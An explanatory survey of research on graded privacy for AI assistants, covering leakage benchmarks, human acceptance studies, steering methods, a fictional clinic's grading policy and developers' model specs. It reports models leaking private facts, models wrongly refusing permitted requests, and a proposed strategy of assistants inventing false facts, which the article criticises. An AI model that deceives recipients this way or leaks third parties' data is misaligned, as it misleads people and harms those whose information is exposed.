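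This matters for grading because an ε of 16 reduces accuracy and guarantees almost no privacy. Selective protection might reduce the overall loss of accuracy by leaving most tokens free of noise. But it would concentrate the noise on names, numbers and diagnoses, where a false statement could do the most harm. A model that invents an illness for Ines may hurt her as much as one that reveals her real illness.

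### The same ε, different leaks

*Empirical Privacy Variance* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a smaller privacy budget ε does not always mean less leakage. A developer could turn grades into training rules by giving each grade its own budget, such as 2 for diagnoses and 8 for phone numbers, but this would not guarantee that diagnoses leak less.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on profiles of fictional authors, using up to 60 combinations of batch size, number of steps and learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. They adjusted the noise so that every version had the same privacy guarantee, and kept only the versions that had learned the material well. Then they asked each model what genre each author writes in. At an ε of 8, some versions revealed more than 80% of the genres and others very few. The training data contained several paraphrases of each profile,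 so a genre appeared in more than one privacy unit, which helps explain how so much could leak. It doesn't explain the differences between versions, because they all had the same data.

Higher learning rates, larger batches and more steps all increased leakage, and the learning rate mattered most. Developers often raise these settings to get a better model from a fixed privacy budget, so some of the improvement comes with more leakage of the secrets. The spread between versions also grew with model size, the amount of data and ε.

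These results are consistent with the mathematics, because ε is an upper limit on leakage and every version stayed under it. But Hu and colleagues conclude that a regulator can't use ε as a certificate of safety. Even if tests show that one model with an ε of 8 is safe enough, another with an ε of 4 may leak more. They recommend limiting both ε and the measured leakage wherever the risks are well understood. For a hospital, that would mean setting a maximum ε for diagnoses and a maximum share of planted diagnoses that an auditor can extract from the finished model.

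## Deciding how much to reveal in an answer

A system that finds someone's diagnosis in a personnel file or an email has to decide how much of it to put in an answer, however its model was trained. It can withhold the fact or tell it in full. It can also replace a detail with a broader category, so that "epilepsy" becomes "a health condition", or share the information without indicating whom it concerns. If a manager at the shipping firm is planning a trip to a supplier, the assistant can mention that one traveller will need a lift without naming Ines Halvorsen.

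### Nine versions of the same disclosure

In *CIDER*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how people react to such in-between answers. They took 60 scenarios from PrivacyLens, a collection by Shao and colleagues of cases in which someone shares information in breach of a privacy norm. For each scenario, a language model wrote nine messages, one for each combination of three levels of granularity (how much detail a disclosure gives) and three levels of identifiability. In August 2025, 169 people in the United States judged about ten scenarios each, answering yes or no to whether they would be comfortable with each message. This produced 14,850 judgements.

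*It's My Agent, Not Me* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same survey, prints all nine messages for one scenario. A woman has survived violence by her partner, and a friend of hers writes to a mutual friend about her new routine. The vaguest anonymous message is "A friend of mine is settling into a healthier daily routine." The most detailed identified message includes her name, her jog in the park every morning, and the name of the centre where she went to a meeting, which her former partner could use to find her.

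The table shows the share of participants who accepted each version, averaged over all the scenarios.

| | Not identifiable | Partly identifiable | Directly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 73.76% | 56.91% | 36.73% |
| Moderately detailed | 67.64% | 51.03% | 33.33% |
| Very detailed | 55.94% | 44.42% | 29.21% |

Acceptance fell with every step towards more detail or clearer identity. On average, going from anonymous to identified lowered it by about 33 percentage points, compared with about 13 for going from general to very detailed. More people accepted a very detailed anonymous story than a vague one that identified its subject. The study may exaggerate both effects, because participants were told to judge by detail and identifiers, and the web page highlighted these in each message.

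Every scenario breaches a norm, so an assistant that followed norms strictly would send none of the messages. Participants accepted 49.89% of them. That doesn't prove the norms wrong, since the people in the scenarios were invented and nobody bore any consequences. Only 42 of the 169 participants answered as the person whose information the message contained. The others answered as the sender or the recipient, although in some scenarios the sender was sharing their own information.

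In the earlier paper by Guo and colleagues, about half of the participants imagined that the sender's AI assistant had written the message and sent it automatically. These participants were less tolerant of identifying details, as were people who reported a stronger need for privacy. Recipients of other people's stories, however, were more willing to accept detailed anonymous messages when an assistant sent them. An assistant therefore can't safely copy its user's habits, because someone who would name a friend in their own message may object when software does it for them.

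### Predicting one person's choices

A simple threshold does fairly well on these judgements. Going by the acceptance rates in the table, an assistant that sent every version that didn't directly identify the subject and withheld the rest would match participants' answers 61.2% of the time. If the assistant has to treat everyone alike, grading detail as well as identity would raise this only to 62.4%, even if it picked the majority's answer for each of the nine versions.

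People differ far more than that. Two people who judged the same scenario in the same role disagreed on about 41% of the versions. One person's answers for two different scenarios also differed on about 36% of the versions. Guo and colleagues therefore tested whether 12 language models could predict an individual's answers. With no information about the person, GPT-5.4 was right 61.87% of the time, about as often as the fixed rules. After reading the person's answers in six other scenarios, it was right 72.45% of the time, the best result in the study. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained the most, rising from 60.57% to 71.98%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, never did better than 59.70%.

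The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 reduced versions of the history. With only the person's 54 yes-or-no answers, it reached 65.86%, so about four points of the eleven-point gain came from knowing how generally permissive the person was. Labels for each version's detail and identifiability added about three points, and the full text of the scenarios and messages added about four. Nobody asked participants the same question twice, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining 28% comes from inconsistency in their answers that no model could predict.

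The type of mistake models make changes after they read a person's history, which overall accuracy does not show. An assistant discloses too much when it acts on a wrongly predicted acceptance and withholds too much when it acts on a wrongly predicted refusal. The table shows how often three models made each mistake before and after reading a person's history.

| Version and model | Refusals predicted as acceptances | Acceptances predicted as refusals |
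|---|---|---|
| General, anonymous: GPT-5.4 | 80% → 57% | 15% → 13% |
| General, anonymous: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% → 66% | 27% → 10% |
| General, anonymous: Qwen3.5-9B | 48% → 74% | 47% → 17% |
| Very detailed, identified: GPT-5.4 | 2% → 10% | 91% → 55% |
| Very detailed, identified: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% → 7% | 70% → 59% |
| Very detailed, identified: Qwen3.5-9B | 27% → 3% | 56% → 80% |

Qwen3.5-9B seems to have learned from the histories that people on average accept anonymous messages but not identified ones, and to have applied this pattern too rigidly. GPT-5.4 became more willing to predict that people would accept detailed, identified messages, which corrected many mistakes but introduced some of the more harmful kind. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 reduced both kinds of mistake for all nine versions.

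Models sometimes got all nine versions of a scenario wrong. In 261 of 433 such cases, the participant had accepted everything and the model predicted they would accept nothing, while the reverse happened in 64. In one of the 261, a coach told a close friend about an athlete's medical problem. GPT-5.4's reasoning cited coaches' duty of confidentiality, but the participant accepted every message.

In 71.70% of cases, GPT-5.4's predictions were also at least as close to a person's answers as the average of the other participants' answers was. This test is easier than it looks, because the distance from a yes-or-no answer to the average of other people's answers equals the average distance to each of their answers. The model was in effect compared with one other participant chosen at random. A majority vote of the others would have been a harder baseline.

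### From one secret to a hundred memories

Most tests of disclosure by language models are coarser than this survey. An early one, ConfAIde (2023), includes scenarios in which somebody confides a secret and a third person later asks about it. The model answers on behalf of the person who was told, and its reply either reveals the secret or doesn't. GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately 39% of the time.

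PrivacyLens (2024) studies the problem in ordinary office work. The model acts as an agent. It receives a user's instruction and the results of earlier tool calls, such as mailbox searches, and writes the final message. Another model then judges, again with a yes or no, whether the message contains anything that should have been left out. The main finding was that models could often recognize a privacy norm when asked about it directly and still break it while carrying out a task.

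*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) supplied much more information. It used ten invented people with about 147 personal facts each, covering finance, health, law, relationships and other areas. The model received all of one person's facts as memories from earlier conversations, along with a task such as applying for a loan, and wrote a message to the recipient. The same fact could be necessary for one task and inappropriate for another.

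To label the facts, the researchers had GPT-5 play three kinds of people from privacy surveys: one who distrusts organizations, one who weighs costs and benefits, and one who is unconcerned. They kept a label only if all three always agreed. On average, a task had 6.7 necessary facts and 83.7 inappropriate ones, and more than a third of the facts went unlabelled. This leaves out the middle of the scale, where a graded answer would matter most.

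The scoring also ignores partial disclosure, because the judge, another language model, counts a fact as revealed only if the message states its entire value. If the memory records that a man's doctor increased his blood pressure medication on a particular date, telling his landlord that he takes the medication doesn't count as a leak. Likewise, a vague mention earns no credit when the task requires the fact.

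Even under this lenient definition, the models leaked a lot. The violation rate is the share of facts that a model revealed in at least one inappropriate task, with five attempts at each task.

| Model | Violation rate | Necessary facts shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.82% | 43.95% |
| GPT-5 | 25.08% | 56.61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.44% | 59.07% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.14% | 57.63% |

In many mistakes, the model chose the right subject but revealed too much detail. One model told a company's benefits coordinator the case number of an employee's divorce, when only the divorce itself was relevant. Mireshghallah and colleagues call this a "granularity failure". Stricter privacy instructions reduced the violations but also made GPT-5 leave out necessary facts. Letting a Qwen model reason before answering reduced violations with almost no such loss.

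### Newer models, judged with people's help

*PrivacyAlign* gives the most recent results. Each scenario contains a user's instruction, the results of 3 to 14 tool calls, and 5 to 10 remembered facts. The model writes an email, a chat message or a public post, which gets yes-or-no labels. A response "leaks" if it includes sensitive information that doesn't belong there, "omits" if it lacks something the task needs, and is "clean" if it does neither. People annotated two responses to each scenario, and two judge models read those annotations before scoring new responses.

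The table gives results on 200 test scenarios, first with an ordinary prompt and then with instructions to be careful about privacy. The last row shows the effect of a training method explained below. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

| Model | Leaks | Omits | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% → 14.5% | 18.3% → 17.5% | 63.2% → 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% → 22.8% | 10.8% → 16.5% | 57.9% → 64.4% |
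| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.4% → 30.3% | 36.1% → 32.6% | 37.3% → 47.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 56.1% → 52.9% | 53.4% → 53.2% | 19.1% → 21.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, trained on annotations | 28.6% → 17.8% | 51.2% → 55.5% | 32.6% → 33.7% |

These rates are higher than they would be in everyday use, because the researchers kept only scenarios in which other models had leaked. The judges were GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so each also graded its own answers.

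Yes-or-no labels count every leak equally, however sensitive the information. In one scenario, GPT-5.5 included a charity's bank balance in a grant request to a foundation. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 emailed a logistics officer about food rations and included medical notes on malnourished children, although the officer needed only names, family sizes and registration numbers. A sensitivity grade could give the second leak more weight. A model that leaks only trivial details might then rank above one that leaks slightly less often but reveals more sensitive information.

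The omission figures are less certain than the leak figures. Pairs of annotators agreed 75.8% of the time on whether a response omitted something, but they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance (0.165² + 0.835²), because they marked only 16.5% of responses as omitting anything. Annotators also saw the two responses but not the underlying records, so they mostly noticed an omission when the other response included the missing item.

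### Training on people's judgements

The same annotations can train a model. The method in *PrivacyAlign* works as follows.

1. The model writes four responses to a training scenario.
2. A frozen copy of the original model reads what people wrote about two earlier responses to that scenario, including their reasons.
3. With those comments as guidance, the copy compares every pair of the new responses and scores which is better.
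4. Each response gets a reward equal to its average score against the other three. A response less than half as long as the earlier ones loses points, since the easiest way to avoid leaks is to write almost nothing.
5. The training program adjusts the weights to make the better responses more likely.

Training cut the leak rate of Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a small model, from 56.1% to 28.6% and hardly changed its omission rate, which started at 53.4%. Two other methods also reduced leaks, but partly by making the model say less. One, which rewards the model for leaving out strings on a forbidden list, reduced leaks to 38.3% but raised omissions to 61.5%. The other, which trains a separate model to imitate the annotators' verdicts without seeing their comments on the scenario, reduced leaks to 27.8% but raised omissions to 62.4%.

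Even the best-trained small model is far less useful than a leading model, since about half its responses lack something the task needs. Small models still matter for privacy because people can run them on their own devices instead of sending private information to a company.

### Norms inside the model

Training might be unnecessary if models can already tell appropriate disclosures from inappropriate ones but fail to act on that knowledge. In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026) looked for evidence of this in four older models with seven or eight billion weights.

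While a model reads a passage, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called its internal state. The researchers wrote 500 pairs of scenarios, such as a doctor discussing a patient's depression with a specialist and the same doctor discussing it at a dinner party. They trained a probe, a simple program that reads the internal state and predicts whether the disclosure is appropriate. The probe also worked on scenarios from ConfAIde, which it had not seen in training. Given one appropriate and one inappropriate disclosure, it ranked them correctly up to 84% of the time.

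Yet Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models, gave away private information in 42.5% of 200 role-playing scenarios. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the norms but doesn't reliably act on them. A probe can't fully establish this, because the model may not use the information in its internal state to choose the next word.

They then tried to change the model's behaviour by steering, which means adding numbers to the internal state as the model writes. They first found a direction in the internal state for each of three parts of an information flow: the type of information, the recipient, and the condition of transfer. If h is the internal state at one layer, the steered state is

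h′ = h + α × (v_type + v_recipient + v_condition)

Here the three v's are the directions, and α sets the strength. At a strength of 1, leaks in the role-playing scenarios fell from 42.5% to 0.5%. On ConfAIde, leaks fell from 24.1% to 2.6% at a strength of 0.5.

Even at a strength of 0.5, steering reduced the model's helpfulness on 200 ordinary requests unrelated to privacy from 4.58 to 1.04 on a scale from 1 to 5. Wang and colleagues call this loss manageable because a developer could use weaker steering, but 0.5 was the lowest strength they tried. The method also failed on one of the four models, Llama 2, which leaked more on ConfAIde with a strength of 1 (43.3%) than with no steering (23.7%).

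A more selective method changes the internal state only as the situation requires. Kim, Yang and Jung (2026), in *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention*, gave models a user's rule, such as sharing only basic contact details, and tested whether they answered or refused requests for single items in the user's profile. The rule failed to change whether Gemma 3 4B answered in 74% of the cases where it should have.

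Their method trains probes on attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another. The probes predict whether the model should answer or refuse, and the program then adjusts only the most relevant heads to favor that decision. With the contact-details rule, Gemma's wrongful refusals fell from 37.82% to 6.72% and its wrongful disclosures from 40.78% to 3.76%. Results were less consistent elsewhere. With a rule that allowed health information, Qwen2.5-7B wrongly refused less often (26.55%, down from 41.51%) but wrongly disclosed slightly more (7.79%, up from 6.77%). The method improves the choice between answering and refusing but does not add partial answers.

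### The least information that serves the purpose

In *Say Something Else*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) start from the purpose of a message instead of a list of forbidden items. They call the task "information sufficiency", or achieving the user's goal while revealing as little private information as possible. For example, if an employee needs an afternoon off for a job interview elsewhere, the manager only has to know when to arrange cover.

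They compared an unprotected reply with three ways of doing this. A model could suppress the private fact, generalize it, or replace it with a false one, such as calling the interview a training session. They call the last method pseudonymization, although the word usually refers to replacing names and other identifiers. Seven models wrote replies in 792 scenarios. Another model, playing the recipient, then asked two natural follow-up questions.

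Another model then read the whole conversation and guessed the private facts. An exact guess scored 1, a guess of the right category 0.5 and anything else 0. Few other tests use graded scoring. The combined score multiplies usefulness by one minus the leakage.

| Strategy | Leakage | Usefulness | Combined score | Rise in exact guesses after follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.694 | 6.2 points |
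| Suppress | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.730 | 8.3 points |
| Generalize | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.664 | 11.8 points |
| Replace with a false fact | 0.22 | 0.94 | 0.764 | 3.9 points |

Generalizing did worst overall, even worse than no protection, partly because of how the test is scored. A reply that mentions "a health matter" reveals the category by design, and the test counts that as half a leak. A user who doesn't mind the manager knowing that much wouldn't consider it a leak.

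The scoring doesn't explain the last column, though, because it counts only exact guesses. Xiao and colleagues found that vague replies sounded evasive and prompted more pointed questions, and the models then moved closer to the truth. This is partly a weakness in how the models handled the questions, since an assistant that repeated its first answer would reveal no more in the third message than in the first.

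False facts scored highest because they left the recipient satisfied. Xiao and colleagues argue that using them limits disclosure without deceiving anyone in a way that matters, since the recipient still gets what they need to act. They restrict the method to the user's own information and exclude medical, legal and safety-critical settings. But in their own example, someone asks their partner about a colleague's disciplinary case, and the assistant replies that the partner has mixed up the names and describes an invented employee. This reply gives false information about a third person and leads the partner to doubt an accurate memory.

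Their comparison with everyday manners is also weaker than it seems. In one of their examples, someone tells a manager about "a personal appointment" instead of therapy, which is vague but true. Most people would accept that more readily than an invented training session, which the manager might record or pay for. A model rated how useful the replies were, but the rating didn't cover what happens if the recipient discovers the lie.

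The choice of strategy also mattered less than the situation. Differences between scenarios accounted for 98.4% of the variation in the combined score, while differences between strategies accounted for 1.0%. In most scenarios, the fact either came out or stayed hidden regardless of what the model did. For example, a request for a work schedule that fits around chemotherapy reveals an illness however carefully the assistant words it.

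### Traits that no file contains

All these tests begin with a list of facts to protect. But when a model infers a trait, as in Staab and colleagues' experiments with Reddit posts, that trait may not be stated anywhere in its material. A system that grades stored items would give each post a low grade and miss the inferred trait.

Suppose that 1 in 100 people has epilepsy. A colleague learns from the assistant that Ines has stopped driving, and suppose this is 20 times as common among people with epilepsy as among others. The colleague also learns that she has regular neurology appointments, and suppose these are 30 times as common. If the clues are independent, each one multiplies the odds:

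odds after both clues = (1/99) × 20 × 30 ≈ 6.1

The first clue alone raises the probability of epilepsy from 1% to about 17%, and the second alone raises it to about 23%. Together they raise it to about 86%, assuming they don't overlap. The true figure would be lower, because other neurological illnesses also stop people driving. An assistant that checked each answer separately and allowed any that left the probability below 50% would reveal both clues.

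An assistant can refuse to guess at a named person's health, but someone could still ask about her calendar and travel arrangements and infer her condition from the answers. To catch this, the system would have to grade what a recipient could conclude from an answer combined with everything they already know. It can keep track of what it has told them, but it has no record of what they learned elsewhere.

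Refusal also doesn't protect public posts, because anyone can paste them into an unfiltered model on their own computer. The main protection is for writers to leave out details before posting.

### When vague answers add up

Removing a name protects a person less than the first table suggests, because whether someone can be identified depends on who is reading. In the scenario about the woman who survived violence, a stranger would learn little from the words "our close friend", but the recipient is a friend of both women and may know at once who is meant.

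Several anonymous answers can identify someone even to a reader who knows little. Suppose the shipping firm has 400 employees and the assistant gives three answers about an unnamed colleague. She works in purchasing, as 1 in 20 employees do. She can't drive at present, which is true of 1 in 20, and she was away on Tuesday, as was 1 in 10. If these are unrelated, the expected number of employees who fit all three by chance is

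400 × 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 0.1

The description therefore almost certainly fits only Ines. Ko and colleagues' agents identified people from old search histories in much the same way.

Ordinary use also creates more chances for a mistake. If a fact has a 1% chance of slipping out in each inappropriate task, it has about a 33% chance of slipping out at least once in 40 tasks (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). In the tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues, GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the facts inappropriately after one task and 9.6% after 40. With five attempts at each task, the figure was 25.1%, because the model leaked different facts each time. These totals cover many recipients, and no single person would usually learn that much, since a landlord and a loan officer, for example, seldom share information. The total is a better guide to the risk within one firm, where colleagues talk to each other.

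Vague answers protect least against people who know someone well. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, when the recipient was a partner or another intimate and the fact could lead to discrimination, generalizing the fact had almost the same combined score as no protection (0.824 and 0.823). For example, a partner who has noticed the hospital appointments can easily work out what "a health matter" means.

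A vague answer can still protect someone if the assistant would give the same answer when there was nothing to hide. Suppose 20 of the firm's employees are away, 12 on holiday, 5 ill and 3 for other reasons. If the assistant describes all 20 as "on leave", a colleague who asks about Ines learns only that she is away, and the chance that she is ill is 5 in 20, or 25%. If it describes the 12 as "on holiday" and the other 8 as "on leave", a colleague who is told that Ines is "on leave" can infer that the chance is 5 in 8, or about 63%. How much a phrase reveals therefore depends on what the assistant says about other people, so nobody can judge it by checking one answer at a time.

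## Writing a graded policy

An assistant can withhold a fact, blur it or tell it in full, and somebody has to write down when it should do which. Without a written policy, the choice depends on how a model happens to read each case, and nobody can show afterwards that it chose wrongly. A usable policy has to settle five matters:

- the scale, with definitions that two people would apply in the same way
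- the circumstances that move an item up or down
- what happens to an item at each grade, in training and in answers
- what the system does when it can't tell which grade applies
- who may change a grade, and for whom

Existing schemes leave some of these questions open. China's five-level health standard defines levels and permitted users but deals mainly with medical records, not with models trained on them. The Traditional Knowledge Labels are clear about who sets the conditions but rely on readers to comply.

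Policy writers can easily forget to set a default for uncertain cases. When Telkamp and Hulsebos's system for humanitarian data finds no information-sharing protocol for a country, it uses a template based on what protocols in different countries have in common. This works for a dataset that an expert will check before release, but a chatbot that answers strangers within seconds probably needs a stricter default.

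### A worked policy for a health assistant

The policy below is an illustration for a fictional clinic, and no organisation uses it. The clinic, where Ines Halvorsen sees her neurologist, runs an assistant that answers messages from patients, staff and outsiders. The clinic also fine-tunes the model on its own letters so that the assistant writes in the clinic's style.

| Grade | What starts here | In training | In answers |
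|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open | Opening hours, doctors' names | Train normally | Tell anyone |
| 2. Personal | Phone numbers, appointment times | Replace with invented details | Tell the patient and clinic staff, and offer to pass on messages from others |
| 3. Medical | Diagnoses, medication, test results | Use differential privacy, with all of one patient's records as the privacy unit | Tell the patient and whoever is treating them, after an identity check |
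| 4. High-risk | HIV status, pregnancy, psychiatric notes | Leave out | As for grade 3, but staff must also give a reason, which the assistant records |
| 5. Closed | Passwords, the new address of a patient who has fled a violent partner | Leave out | Never tell anyone, and hand the request to a member of staff |

Four rules go with the table.

1. An answer takes the grade of the most sensitive thing the recipient could work out from it, including from what the assistant has already told them.
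2. A suspected illness has the same grade as a confirmed one. A count of at least 20 patients drops to grade 1.
3. If two grades seem possible, the assistant uses the higher one and asks the patient. If the patient can't reply in time, the doctor on call decides.
4. Patients may raise the grade of anything about themselves, and may lower grades 2 to 4 for a person they name. The clinic's privacy officer sets the starting grades. The assistant may raise a grade during a conversation but never lower one.

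Suppose a woman writes that she is Ines's sister, is driving her to the clinic and needs the time of the appointment. Appointment times start at grade 2, so the assistant should offer to pass on a message. But "I'll let Ines know" confirms that Ines is a patient, which is a medical fact. Under rule 1 the assistant needs a reply it could give about anybody, such as "If we have a patient of that name, we'll forward your message." If Ines has named her sister under rule 4, the assistant can tell the sister the time.

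Ines has had a seizure and is unconscious, and an emergency doctor at another hospital asks what medication she takes. Medication is grade 3 and the doctor is treating her, so the assistant only has to check the doctor's identity. It calls the hospital's published number, confirms that the doctor works there, and gives the drug and the dose but not the rest of her file. If nobody answers, the assistant can't be sure and can't ask Ines, so the doctor on call decides. If rule 3 ended at "ask the patient", Ines would go without treatment that depended on the answer.

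A manager preparing a funding report asks how many patients have HIV. There are 24, so the count is grade 1 and the assistant gives it. The manager then asks how many of them are over 25. The answer, 23, also passes the test of 20, but the two answers together reveal that exactly one patient with HIV is 25 or younger, and a manager who knows the clinic may know who it is. Rule 1 therefore puts the second answer at grade 4. If the assistant rounded all such counts to the nearest ten, it could answer "about 20" both times. The rule still fails if two managers each ask one question and share the answers.

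A simpler policy would give everything to the patient and the staff treating them, and nothing to anyone else. It would handle the emergency doctor as well as the graded policy does and the sister almost as well, but it would refuse the manager a harmless total. Most of the graded policy's benefit in answers therefore comes from considering who is asking. In answers, grades 3 and 4 differ only by a recorded reason, and the clinic could merge them without losing much. They differ more in training. The policy uses one privacy budget and one cut-off there because thresholds often do nearly as well as individual budgets.

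### From many ratings to one rule

The clinic still has to decide each item's starting grade. It could ask a panel to rate the items, but it would then need a way to combine the ratings into one grade. In *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants*, Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2024) compared several methods while building a test for assistants that fill in online forms.

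They paired 51 types of information with 14 kinds of form, from a credit card application to a burger restaurant's newsletter. For each pair, eight people rated whether the form needs the information to serve its purpose. A 5 meant that almost all US citizens would agree that it does, and a 1 meant that almost all would agree that it doesn't. A 4 meant that most might agree that it does but 5–10% might not, and a 2 meant that most might agree that it doesn't but 5–10% might not. A 3 meant that people are probably split and the assistant should ask the user.

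Suppose the eight ratings for one pair are 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3. The table shows the label each method would give this pair and how many of the real pairs got each label.

| Method | "Yes" requires | Example | Yes | Unsure | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Every rating is 5 | Unsure | 16 | 386 | 340 |
| Relaxed consensus | Every rating is 4 or 5 | Unsure | 38 | 310 | 394 |
| No veto | No rating is below 3 | Yes | 50 | 232 | 460 |
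| Mean | The average is above 4 | Yes (4.25) | 76 | 156 | 510 |

The conditions for "no" mirror those for "yes", so under the no-veto method, a "no" requires every rating to be 3 or lower. The paper's sentence defining the mean is garbled, so the table follows its most plausible reading. The counts add up to 742 instead of 714 (51 times 14), which means the paper contains an error somewhere. Neither problem changes the pattern.

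Under the mean method, a large majority can outvote a strong objection. If seven people give a 5 and one gives a 1, the average is 4.5 and the answer is "yes". If six give a 5 and two give a 1, the average is exactly 4, which is not enough for a "yes". Under the no-veto method, a single 1 or 2 makes the result "unsure". In the example above, changing the 3 to a 2 would lower the mean to 4.125, still a "yes", but would change the no-veto result to "unsure".

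However, one person can also veto a "no" by rating an item 4 or 5, so an assistant would ask users about items that seven of the eight raters would withhold. Where disclosure does more harm than withholding, a clinic might prefer to let any objection stop a disclosure but require more than one vote to reopen a refusal. Under the no-veto method, an item that all eight people rate 3 also meets the conditions for both "yes" and "no", although the raters agree that the assistant should ask.

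Relaxed consensus can hide a minority that the raters expect to object. Eight ratings of 4 produce a "yes", but each 4 means the rater believes 5–10% of people might object.

A veto also depends on who is on the panel. Suppose that 5% of patients would be in danger if others learned their religion, and that raters speak only for themselves. A random panel of eight would have about a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of including none of these patients, leaving nobody to cast the veto. With 100 raters the chance falls to 0.6%, but then someone will veto nearly every item, and the method will almost always return "unsure". As with surveys, the clinic would have to recruit from this minority deliberately.

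"Unsure" also has a drawback, because the assistant then interrupts the user. If form fields were drawn evenly from the rated pairs, the assistant would ask between three and four questions on a seven-field form under consensus and one or two under the mean. Real forms seldom include fields that obviously don't belong, so the true numbers are probably higher.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues let legal requirements override the panel's ratings. For example, anyone who buys goods for more than $10,000 in cash in the United States must provide a tax identification number, even if the panel disagrees. With the no-veto method, using legal norms raised the number of "yes" labels from 50 to 87 and cut the "unsure" ones from 232 to 185. A clinic could also let the law decide for diseases that doctors must report.

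The researchers also had the assistant imitate a single rater instead of the group. This rater had marked far fewer fields as necessary than the others, and said that a credit card application doesn't need a social security number, which is technically correct because non-citizens can identify themselves in other ways. When imitating this rater, the assistant shared almost nothing that the rater would have withheld (1%, down from 17%), but it filled in only 51% of the fields that the rater considered necessary, down from 83%.

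### Rules from one person's past choices

A policy that lets patients change their own sensitivity grades needs a way to apply those changes to new cases. Asking patients every time tires them, and guessing from their past answers leads to errors that are hard to trace.

*Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) presents ARIEL, a system that relies partly on logic to infer a user's privacy decisions from earlier ones. Suppose a user has allowed an agent to give her bank her full social security number to open an account, and the bank now asks for only part of the number for the same purpose. Approval of the more sensitive disclosure implies approval of the less sensitive one, so the agent can go ahead. Likewise, a refusal to share part of the number implies a refusal to share all of it.

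The language model uses a user's earlier decisions to build a ranking, for instance of types of data by sensitivity, and places the old and new requests on it. A fixed rule then checks whether an earlier decision settles the new request. If none does, the agent asks the user. Each automatic answer follows from a specific earlier decision, so the user can see why the agent acted.

The researchers tested ARIEL on people's judgements about smart home assistants and education, using models that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Compared with showing the model the same past decisions, ARIEL closed up to 40.6% of the remaining gap to a perfect F1 score on requests that users would approve. The F1 score penalises both missed approvals and false ones. Smaller models gained more, and ARIEL worked with as few as 20 past decisions.

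This rule is a good use of a graded scale because it needs only the order of the grades, and people agree more about the order than about the levels. But the order can be wrong. Ines may want colleagues to know that she has epilepsy, so that they can help during a seizure, and still object to an assistant telling them that she has "a health condition", which would leave them guessing. Any ranking by detail would treat the vaguer statement as less sensitive, so the rule would approve it.

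Flemings and colleagues also assume that requests are genuine. A caller who successfully posed as the user's bank would benefit from every approval the user had ever given the bank.

### What AI developers publish

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version assigns each instruction one of five levels of authority (OpenAI, 2025). Nobody in a conversation can override root-level rules. Only OpenAI's own messages can override system-level rules. OpenAI or the developer can override developer-level rules, and either of them or the user can override user-level rules. Guidelines have the least authority, and context alone can override them. For example, a request to talk like a pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing.

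These levels measure how easily someone can change a rule, and the clinic's policy also needs a separate scale for how sensitive a fact is. Rule 4 of that policy is a small version of OpenAI's hierarchy, with patients, a privacy officer and the assistant in place of users, developers and the model.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, more capable models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the rules are still defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

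In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions line by line. He found the hierarchy essentially unchanged, but OpenAI now explains the purpose of its firm, root-level rules with more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information and breaches of the law. He thinks this is a mistake because it comes at the expense of preventing physical harm and protecting the chain of command.

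Below the firm limits, the treatment of personal information depends on context. A new section of OpenAI's Model Spec covers what a model may do with earlier conversations, stored memories, files and tool results. The model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). It has to weigh the benefit of using context against risks such as outdated information or the wrong audience. When a matter is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be costly, it should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a supplier's bank details have changed.

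OpenAI also uses the term "contextual integrity". In its example, a woman tells the model about her pregnancy in one conversation and later asks it to write to her colleagues. The model must not mention the pregnancy in that message. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, adds that the message is about changing restaurants.

Almost everyone would agree with that answer, so the example is of limited use. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about many of the new examples, whose answers he calls "overdetermined". A harder case would be a colleague asking why the restaurant had to change. "She'd rather avoid raw fish and wine" doesn't mention a pregnancy, but the colleague would work it out at once. A firm rule against exposing private information doesn't settle this case, because the model still has to judge which sentences expose it.

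Anthropic takes a different approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The constitution lists individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values that Claude should weigh against others, including access to information, in no fixed order. Privacy is not one of the few hard constraints, which include never helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. The constitution is firmer about businesses that build on Claude, which can't have it help with clearly illegal acts against their own users, such as collecting their data without authorisation. Mowshowitz describes the general contrast as one between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character.

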